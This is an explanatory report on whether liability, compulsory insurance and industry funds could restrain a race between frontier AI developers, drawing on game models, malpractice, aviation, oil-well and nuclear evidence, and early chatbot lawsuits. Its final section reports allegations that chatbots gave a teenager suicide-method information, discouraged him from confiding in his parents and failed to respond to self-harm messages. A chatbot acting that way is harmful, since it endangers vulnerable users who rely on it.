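The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Halving it in the two-team race cuts the risk from 33 to 19 per cent when teams know only their own skill, and from 42 to 23 per cent when they know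 everyone's.

The result about knowledge may depend on each team choosing only once. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms adjust their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

Armstrong and colleagues left damages out of their model, but they are easy to add. If the winning team also had to pay damages equal to the value of the prize after a disaster, five teams that knew neither their own skill nor their rivals' would choose a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 10 per cent. This large effect assumes that the winner could pay and that a court would still exist to enforce payment.

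### Later models with liability or regulation

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why fear of a disaster may not slow a race by itself. In the paper's model, two players are deciding whether to release a very powerful AI, and whoever goes first takes nearly everything. If the AI fails, both suffer the same loss. A player choosing between going first and letting the rival go first faces that loss either way, so it drops out of the comparison, however large it is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

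The argument depends on the rival releasing an equally dangerous system if the player waits. A player that thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates the risk of disaster at 5 per cent from its own system and 10 per cent from its rival's, and a disaster would cost it $1 trillion, going first seems worth an extra $50 billion.

Damages change the comparison because only the player that released the AI pays them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release costs $50 billion, has a 90 per cent chance of going well, and would cost each player $1 trillion if it failed. Without liability, a player will release once the prize is worth about $56 billion. If it had to count both players' losses, it would wait until the prize was worth $278 billion. Liability of $200 billion raises the threshold only to $78 billion. Raising it to $278 billion would take liability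 of $2 trillion, twice the loss to one player. Tan admits that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, and thinks liability is most useful for disasters that society would survive.

Tan wants developers to deposit the money before release and lose it if they release without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. But the $2 trillion figure comes from a formula in which a developer loses the money only if its AI fails. If an uncertified release always forfeits the deposit, $200 billion is enough in this example, and the scheme is more like licensing than liability for harm.

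Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new liability rules or some sharing of the prize. Weil proposes punitive damages to put a price on such accidents before they happen.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how far liability could reduce racing. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize would eliminate more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

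Liability would act on the other force, the danger each laboratory imposes on the rest. Gan's figures imply that removing this force alone would close at least roughly 60 per cent of the gap, and about 80 per cent if the full-speed risk were 25 per cent. (The two forces' shares add up to more than 100 per cent because each force strengthens the other.) So damages could in principle close much of the gap, but only if the laboratory that caused a catastrophe survived to pay them.

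Business customers' demand for safer AI can partly replace the threat of lawsuits over everyday errors. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travelers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue it, and making it liable produces a similar result. It may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis does not cover catastrophes or a race between providers.

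A minimum safety standard raises investment in safety in Tsoy's model, although a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes different assumptions about costs and bargaining, and finds that a weak standard can reduce safety. If the standard covers only the businesses that adapt an AI model, its developer can leave more of the safety work to them.

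### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms are competing for a $100 billion prize. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and its accident risk to 3 per cent.

Cutting corners raises the firm's chance of winning the $100 billion prize by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 billion on average. It also raises the risk of owing $1 trillion in damages by two percentage points, which costs $20 billion on average if the firm would have to pay in full. Such a firm therefore stays careful. If the firm can lose only $200 billion, the extra risk costs it $4 billion on average, so it cuts corners. The threat of damages would deter it only if it had more than $500 billion to lose.

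If victims can prove only half the cases, the expected cost of cutting corners falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, the same as the gain. A court could make up the difference by doubling each award, but this would not help if the firm cannot pay the original one.

These sums assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful firm would owe nothing, so cutting corners would raise its expected damages from zero to $30 billion. Even if victims could prove only half the cases, expected damages would be $15 billion, still enough to deter it. Negligence is therefore the stronger deterrent here, as long as the court can recognise that cutting the corner was careless. But if the firm had only $200 billion to lose, it would expect to pay $6 billion and would still cut corners.

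If both firms cut corners, each is back to a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the chance of at least one accident rises from about 2 to about 6 per cent. The table shows a firm's expected payoff under strict liability, in billions of dollars, after subtracting damages from its share of the prize.

| What the firm can lose | Both careful | Only this firm cuts corners | Only its rival cuts corners | Both cut corners |
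|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| $1 trillion, with half the cases proved | 45 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| $200 billion | 48 | 54 | 38 | 44 |
| Nothing | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

If each firm stands to lose the full $1 trillion, a firm loses $10 billion by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Full liability would therefore end this race without either firm having to trust the other. If each stands to lose $200 billion, a firm gains $6 billion by cutting corners, again whatever its rival does. But if both cut corners, each ends up $4 billion worse off than if both had been careful.

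Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that firms would monitor each other if they had to pay the damages that a culpable rival could not. In this example, one firm's shortcut would raise its rival's expected damages by up to $4 billion. That gives the rival a reason to object, but it does not raise the cost of the shortcut for the firm that takes it.

If a state laboratory that nobody can sue replaces one of the firms, it cuts corners because it would pay no damages. The private firm, if it faces the full $1 trillion, still does better by staying careful, but its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent. This gives it a strong reason to ask for an exemption from liability. An exemption would be worth $20 billion to it in total, because it could cut corners too, return to even odds and stop expecting to pay damages.

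The exemption would expose the public to another $20 billion of expected harm. A government that valued beating the rival state at more than $200 billion would still gain by granting it, because a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning would be worth more than the harm. That threshold would be lower if the government ignored harm to people abroad. Liability can therefore lose political support because it works as intended on a company.

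Real executives do not know these probabilities. An executive who thought that cutting corners added half a percentage point of risk, instead of two, would expect to pay only $5 billion in damages and would go ahead.

The closest thing to a test of such calculations is the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, states that a setback wiped out everything a player had earned. That resembles liability for a firm, which can lose all it owns but no more. Yet raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not make players more careful. A company with lawyers and a finance department may calculate the risk more precisely than the players did.

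### What happened when states limited malpractice damages

Medicine offers more evidence because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Many have capped the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. If the threat of damages makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that the threat of damages made hospitals more careful. They studied five states that adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version for the law site Jotwell, reports that they used hospital billing records to compare these states with 26 that adopted no cap in that period. Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the states with new caps. The rise was gradual, and the additional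 mistakes were seldom fatal.

Engstrom finds the result surprising, because the threat to a careless doctor is weak. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six good claims wins nothing. Insurance usually pays the rest, and premiums seldom depend on a doctor's own record. She also warns that billing records miss some injuries, and that some other change in the five states may explain the result.

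Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found almost no effect from caps on damages. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. After a cap, hospital deaths from selected conditions rose by 0.8 per cent and preventable complications of childbirth fell by 1.2 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, although the data could not rule out increases of up to about 7 per cent.

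Frakes and Jena also examined a different kind of reform, in which some states switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by a national standard. Where care had been worse than average, the switch was followed by about 8 per cent fewer of the deaths and 40 per cent fewer of the complications. Where local practice had been better than the national standard, care did not get worse. In the published version (2016), they wrote more cautiously that quality "may improve" after such reforms.

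Their explanation is that malpractice law mostly requires doctors to do what other doctors do. A larger award makes it more expensive to fall below that level of care but gives doctors no reason to exceed it, whereas a new standard specifies what they should change.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review may have hidden a real effect by pooling subtle changes in state law with other measures, such as claims and insurance premiums. It adds that doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law, and those who don't know about a cap on damages will not respond to it.

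### Why small aircraft had fewer accidents with less liability

In 1994 Congress barred lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a random sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They deliberately included many that had crashed, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet. Once owners could no longer sue the maker, a plane's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from 0.74 to 0.66 per cent. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the final paper's figure as 13.6 per cent.

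Helland and Tabarrok tested whether something else about old planes could explain the fall in accidents. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no drop. Among planes that turned 18 after 1994, they again found a fall of about 11 per cent. Comparing planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar result, but it was not statistically significant.

Liability seems to have made flying more dangerous by making owners and pilots less careful. When they could no longer expect compensation, they retired old planes sooner, flew less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts. The manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because it isolates the customers' behaviour, so it cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful.

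Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, identify another way liability can reduce safety. The aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent, and that the accident rate rose by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000 because people were flying older planes. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which were even more dangerous.

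### Liability and innovation

Liability can also encourage new products by giving companies a reason to design safer ones. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), a study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability raised research and development spending, relative to sales, by 15 per cent at the sample's average level of liability costs. At very high levels, liability lowered this spending, apparently because companies gave up on risky products.

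Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found both effects in medicine. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) reports that patents on medical devices fell after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, presumably because doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to buy safer equipment. But *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines a surge of lawsuits against companies that sold plastics to the makers of medical implants. Patents on new implants fell sharply, although patents on the plastics did not.

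The second case suggests a risk for AI supply chains: a company that provides a general-purpose model for a small fee may refuse to serve hospitals if it could be liable for everything they do with the model. The first result is more favorable to Weil's view that liable companies will look for precautions nobody has thought of yet.

### What the evidence can tell us about AI companies

Many of these findings are compatible because they concern different people and different legal changes. Pilots became more careful when they lost the right to sue, and hospitals may have become less careful when they had less to pay. A cap limits the size of an award, while a new standard changes what a doctor has to do. Zabinski and Black counted injuries that seldom killed, so most would not appear in death rates. Part of the disagreement remains, because Frakes and Jena also measured complications of childbirth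 and found no effect from caps.

The medical results give some support to those who want clear legal standards for AI companies. Ordinary negligence law also defers less to custom than malpractice law does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio, even though few tugs carried one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A court could similarly find that an entire AI industry tests too little, if it understood the technology well enough to say what better testing would involve.

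The aircraft results apply most directly to businesses that use AI. A bank that expects the developer to pay for every mistake may check the model's work less carefully, so it should probably remain liable for its own carelessness. The results apply less well to bystanders injured by an AI system, who can't avoid the risk the way a pilot can by not flying at night. And if liability makes mainstream models expensive, some users may switch to free models whose developers are hard to sue, as some pilots switched to homebuilt planes.

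AI companies may respond to damages more than doctors do. There are only a few frontier developers, they employ lawyers who follow court decisions, and the company itself could have to pay a large award. For common and provable harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, it seems reasonable to expect liability to make developers somewhat more careful. This expectation is weaker for catastrophes, which may happen without the everyday accidents that hospitals can learn from.

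None of these studies covers companies racing for a dominant position. Neither surgeons nor the aircraft makers of the 1980s were competing for a lasting lead over everyone else. In the two-firm example, a firm with $200 billion to lose would stay careful if the prize were $10 billion, because cutting corners would gain it $1 billion and cost it $4 billion. If the prize exceeded $40 billion, the same firm would cut corners under the same law. Damages could therefore have worked well in all these industries and still fail to restrain an AI race.

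## Whether an AI developer could pay for a catastrophe

In the two-firm example, a firm with $200 billion to lose skipped precautions that a richer firm took. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if it causes a disaster whose damages exceed what it can pay.

### Why losses beyond a company's assets do not deter it

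*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so has no more reason to fear that accident than one costing $30,000. Such a person may take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may then be careless about it. Shavell also describes a larger case, in which an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

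Suppose, with invented figures, that a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a person with $30,000 would skip it, because it reduces their expected payment by only $1,500. Under negligence, the same person would take it, because doing so removes their whole expected payment of $3,000. Someone with less than $20,000 would skip it under either rule. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives people enough incentive to take precautions at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, provided the court knows which precaution to demand.

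People in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise have borne.

### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Together, these come to a little over $200 billion.

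The table compares $200 billion with losses of different sizes. The figures for Hurricane Katrina and Covid come from Friedman. Deaths are valued at $10 million each, the figure US regulators use.

| Loss | Size | Share that $200 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the state AI laws | $1 billion | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | All |
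| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 2% |
| Covid in the United States | $16 trillion | Just over 1% |

Anthropic could therefore cover the damage from a disaster on the scale of a very bad hurricane, but almost none of the damage from a pandemic.

Victims might also have to share the money with the company's suppliers. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing power and cannot cancel 70 per cent of them, or $441 billion. If the company went bankrupt owing $1 trillion to victims and the full $441 billion to suppliers, $200 billion would pay about 14 cents on the dollar. The suppliers could probably rent the computers to somebody else, which would reduce their claims and leave more for the victims.

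Anthropic's market value is much larger than its cash. It began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Shareholders could lose all of that, which may make the company more careful than if it had only its cash to lose. Victims could also collect some of it, because a bankruptcy court can approve a plan that gives them shares. The insulation maker Johns-Manville put a large block of its shares into a trust for people its asbestos had injured. But an AI company's shares would be worth little if customers fled or the government banned its models after a disaster.

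A company's market value is also a poor measure of how much liability would deter it in a race, because most of that value is investors' guess at the prize for winning. In the two-firm example, a firm stayed careful only if it had more than five times the prize to lose. A company whose main asset is its chance of winning can never have that much to lose, because the chance is worth no more than the prize itself.

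Google has more to lose, because its parent company, Alphabet, also owns a very profitable advertising business. A small developer that gives its models away may have almost no assets.

### Evidence from oil wells and polluting factories

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil drillers to buy private cover, such as a bond, for damage they could not pay for themselves. The law offers a test of making judgment-proof companies get someone else to guarantee payment. Insurers based the price partly on a driller's safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effect.

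Small drillers could most easily use bankruptcy to escape a large bill, so the law should have affected them most, and it did. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the law took effect than in the two years before, while large drillers' behaviour barely changed. Many small firms cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records, though some expensive drilling stopped.

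Part of the improvement therefore came from removing careless firms rather than making them careful. That still protects the public, but a similar rule for AI could also shut out a careful developer that is too small to get cover.

But Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the bond amounts Texas set in the early 1990s no longer cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the bill for abandoned wells at a record $202 million, with taxpayers paying a growing share. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* describes research, co-written by Boomhower, which found that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale, possibly because rich companies sell old wells to firms that will go bankrupt before paying for the clean-up. A sum written into an AI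 law would probably go out of date much faster than one for oil wells.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction, the US Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision, which made it harder to hold a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup costs. Courts in some parts of the country already gave parents this protection, so factories there served as a comparison group. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

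At the factories where the protection was new, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent over five years compared with the other factories. Akey and Appel found no sign that the plants were producing more. Their use of measures to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15 to 17 per cent. The changes were concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

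This is good evidence that companies take less care when somebody else will bear the loss, although a rise of 5 to 9 per cent suggests only a modest drop in care. The most direct lesson for AI is that a technology company facing strict liability could move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money. When Congress effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shipping and oil companies quickly began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. A law on AI catastrophes would need to let victims reach the parent company's assets.

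Neither study involves a catastrophe or a race. A driller deciding whether to prevent a leak can estimate the risk much better than an AI company can.

### When compulsory insurance makes companies safer

A legislature could require a developer to own enough to pay for any disaster it might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. The problem is extreme for AI, because a rule requiring $10 trillion in assets would in effect ban frontier models.

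Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, requires less money up front. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm has an expected loss of $10 million, so a company could buy cover for it without owning $100 billion. The actual premium would be higher, because the insurer has to keep a lot of money available and is unsure of the odds.

Insurance can also make companies less careful. Shavell's 1986 paper considers a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can check how well the utility trains its staff and adjust the premium, the utility has a reason to train them properly. If it can't, the utility saves money by skimping on training, and the insurer pays for the accident. The public may then be worse off than if the utility had bought no insurance and risked losing its $200 million.

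*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which effect is stronger. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, but he discusses the failures at length. Insurers sometimes inspect their clients, charge careless ones more, refuse claims from those who broke the rules, pay for safety research and even lobby for stricter regulation. In other cases they have underpriced policies to win customers, settled for box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information that could be used in court.

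Trout thinks insurance has the most to add for catastrophes that injure outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose product keeps failing them, but they do much less to protect strangers from a rare disaster. Company leaders are also likely to underestimate a disaster that has never happened. He accepts that insurers will not fill this gap unprompted, and recommends a narrow legal requirement:

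- It would cover catastrophes only, leaving routine claims to the ordinary market.
- It would encourage a single specialist insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers.
- It would forbid a developer to rely on a "pure captive", an insurance company that the developer owns and that insures nobody else.

A captive insurer would use the developer's own money and rely on the developer's own opinion of its model, so it would provide no independent check. A single insurer would also prevent a company in a hurry from threatening to switch to a less demanding one. But it would have great power over the whole industry, and if it were a mutual, the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. If they all wanted to move faster, they could agree to relax the conditions.

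Insurance cannot entirely remove the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that has sold $50 billion of cover will not pay for harm beyond that amount, so it has no more reason than the developer to worry about that additional harm. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

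American nuclear law adds an industry fund to compulsory insurance. In 1957 private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and utilities were unwilling to build without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since amended several times. After an accident at a large commercial reactor, victims are now paid in this order:

1. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
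2. If that runs out, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With around 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion. The operators pay only after an accident, and in yearly instalments.
3. At that point the operators' liability ends. The cap is therefore also a liability shield, a form of protection over which AI companies and their critics argued in 2026.
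4. Congress has promised to take whatever further action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set money aside.

The industry fund has never had to pay. Ordinary insurance covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, which came to about $71 million. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 23 trillion yen (roughly $150 billion), which is more than nine times what the American system could pay.

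An AI version could collect far more from each member. If five developers each promised $100 billion, the fund would hold $500 billion, though five developers probably could not afford that. A small pool is also fragile because leading models resemble each other. A flaw that caused a disaster at one company might exist in the others' models, so all the contributors could face lawsuits at once.

A more serious difference is that every American reactor needs a federal licence and has resident inspectors who watch it operate. Price-Anderson can cap damages because reactor safety does not depend on the threat of having to pay them. Giving AI developers the same cap without requiring a licence would weaken that threat without adding another safeguard.

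### Making rivals pay what the guilty company cannot

Friedman's shared residual liability works like the industry fund but has no cap. He models it on the American funds that collect money from insurers to pay the customers of a competitor that fails.

Suppose an AI company causes $500 billion of harm and can pay only $200 billion. Its four rivals would owe the remaining $300 billion, divided according to how risky each is. If their shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they would pay $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

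Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, and Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, accept outside audits and share tools for controlling models. They might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and offer better terms to members with stronger safeguards. He suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law to remove any doubt that it is legal.

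The nuclear industry shows that companies can police each other. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. But most of those utilities had a local monopoly and lost no customers by helping a neighbour. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would have to let its closest competitors examine the work its lead depends on, unless an outside auditor did the inspecting.

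Careful companies would pay for careless ones. In the example, the safest of the five owes $30 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. Friedman answers this objection by saying that safer companies would owe less, but his suggested formula uses measures such as computing power and AI revenue, which mostly reflect a company's size. A large, careful laboratory could owe more than a small, reckless one, and to cut its bill it would have to shrink rather than improve its safeguards.

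The guilty company might also take more risks if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make it spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers having rivals pay sooner and the guilty company repay them over time. He adds that somebody always bears what a bankrupt company cannot pay. At present the victims do, and they cannot inspect an AI laboratory, whereas competitors at least understand the technology.

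That is a good argument for compensating victims. How much the plan would restrain the race depends on what rivals can do about a company that ignores them. They could expel it from their mutual or report it to a regulator, but a company that expected to win the race might not care. The plan would also leave out foreign and government laboratories, which could gain ground if a disaster at one American company bankrupted the rest.

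### What insurers cover now

Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes, and most customers had not checked for them, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which that omission could lead to disputes over claims.

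Some specialists do sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re insures businesses against AI models that perform worse than promised, and Trout's employer insures companies that use AI agents. These policies are meant for ordinary commercial losses. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help a larger market develop, mainly so that more businesses will use AI.

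Anthropic has told investors that it may not have enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. In its prospectus, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that there may be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have to list such dangers in a prospectus, and do so partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

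A smaller case supports it, however. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was about an eightieth of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

### What a useful insurance market would look like

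The case for relying on insurance would be much stronger if insurers offered a frontier developer $100 billion of catastrophe cover with conditions that changed how it built its models. An insurer might require better protection for a model's weights, or refuse to cover a release until outsiders had finished testing. Insurance would also be making AI safer if one company was charged much more than another of similar size and changed its training methods to lower its premium. If premiums simply rose with revenue, insurers would be charging for the risk without reducing it.

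Such conditions would probably have to apply to every competitor, because a company that voluntarily bought insurance with strict conditions would bear the cost of extra safety testing alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that such testing could affect its competitive position.

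A law requiring developers to have financial cover for a catastrophe would depend on insurers or investors being willing to provide it. If none would cover a frontier model at any price, the legislature would have to keep the model off the market or let the government take on the risk. A government afraid of losing the race would be tempted to take on the risk, and the developer could then release its model without convincing anyone with their own money at stake that it was safe.

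## What AI lawsuits and liability laws have done so far

American courts are already hearing claims about AI, though insurers may be avoiding it. Most of the early claims came from families who blame a chatbot for a death. In 2026 state governments began suing too, and some plaintiffs now want judges to stop companies from developing new models.

### The first settlements over chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after becoming attached to one of the app's characters. According to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia said the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's two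 founders and Google, which now employs them.

In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's main claims go ahead, including negligence and strict product liability. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four similar ones in New York, Colorado and Texas, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

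The filings did not include the amounts the companies would pay, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). This makes the settlements a weaker deterrent, because other developers cannot tell how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

In autumn 2025, before it settled, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Parents had also testified to Congress by then, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company.

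### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods for months and discouraged him from talking to his parents. They also say that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that previously ended such conversations, and that nobody acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages. The case bears on the AI race because the Raines allege that investors pressed OpenAI to release the model early, which shortened its safety testing.

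OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had been suicidal for years, found similar information elsewhere and broke the terms of service. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The month the Raines sued, OpenAI promised that its newer model would offer crisis resources more readily and that parents would be able to monitor their children's use.

A San Francisco court has since combined the Raines' case with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers first asked to combine. Five of those eight concern deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, whom parental controls would not have protected.

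OpenAI also asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide until the state cases had finished, but he refused. The Daily Journal reports that he thought the claims might depend on different facts, because a company's duty to warn is based on which risks it knew about. Evidence that OpenAI knew some users were harming themselves would not necessarily show that it knew others might attack somebody. OpenAI makes a related argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

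Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not, particularly for children. Such a claim is often easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because the state has to show that OpenAI misled the public but not that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death.

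### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, so Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. The judge in Garcia's case disagreed, at least for claims about specific design features. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that judges have also split over whether social media platforms are products. One treated Facebook as a service, while another examined the platforms feature by feature to decide which features resembled products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

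If the California court accepts that description, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Florida ruling concerned an app's features, such as how it presented its characters to a teenager, and did not settle whether a general-purpose model is a product before anyone builds an app around it.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from claims over what other people post, but that defence looks weaker for a chatbot because it writes its own replies.

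So far, these judges have mostly decided whether cases may continue, not who was at fault.

### Why it is hard to blame a design choice

To win a claim for defective design, a family has to connect the death to how the company built the product. An engineer can examine the rung of a broken ladder, but a chatbot's replies depend on billions of numbers that the company's computers adjusted during training, and no programmer wrote the sentence that did the harm. The National Law Review quotes Amodei's admission in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* likewise describes how little developers understand about how their models work internally.

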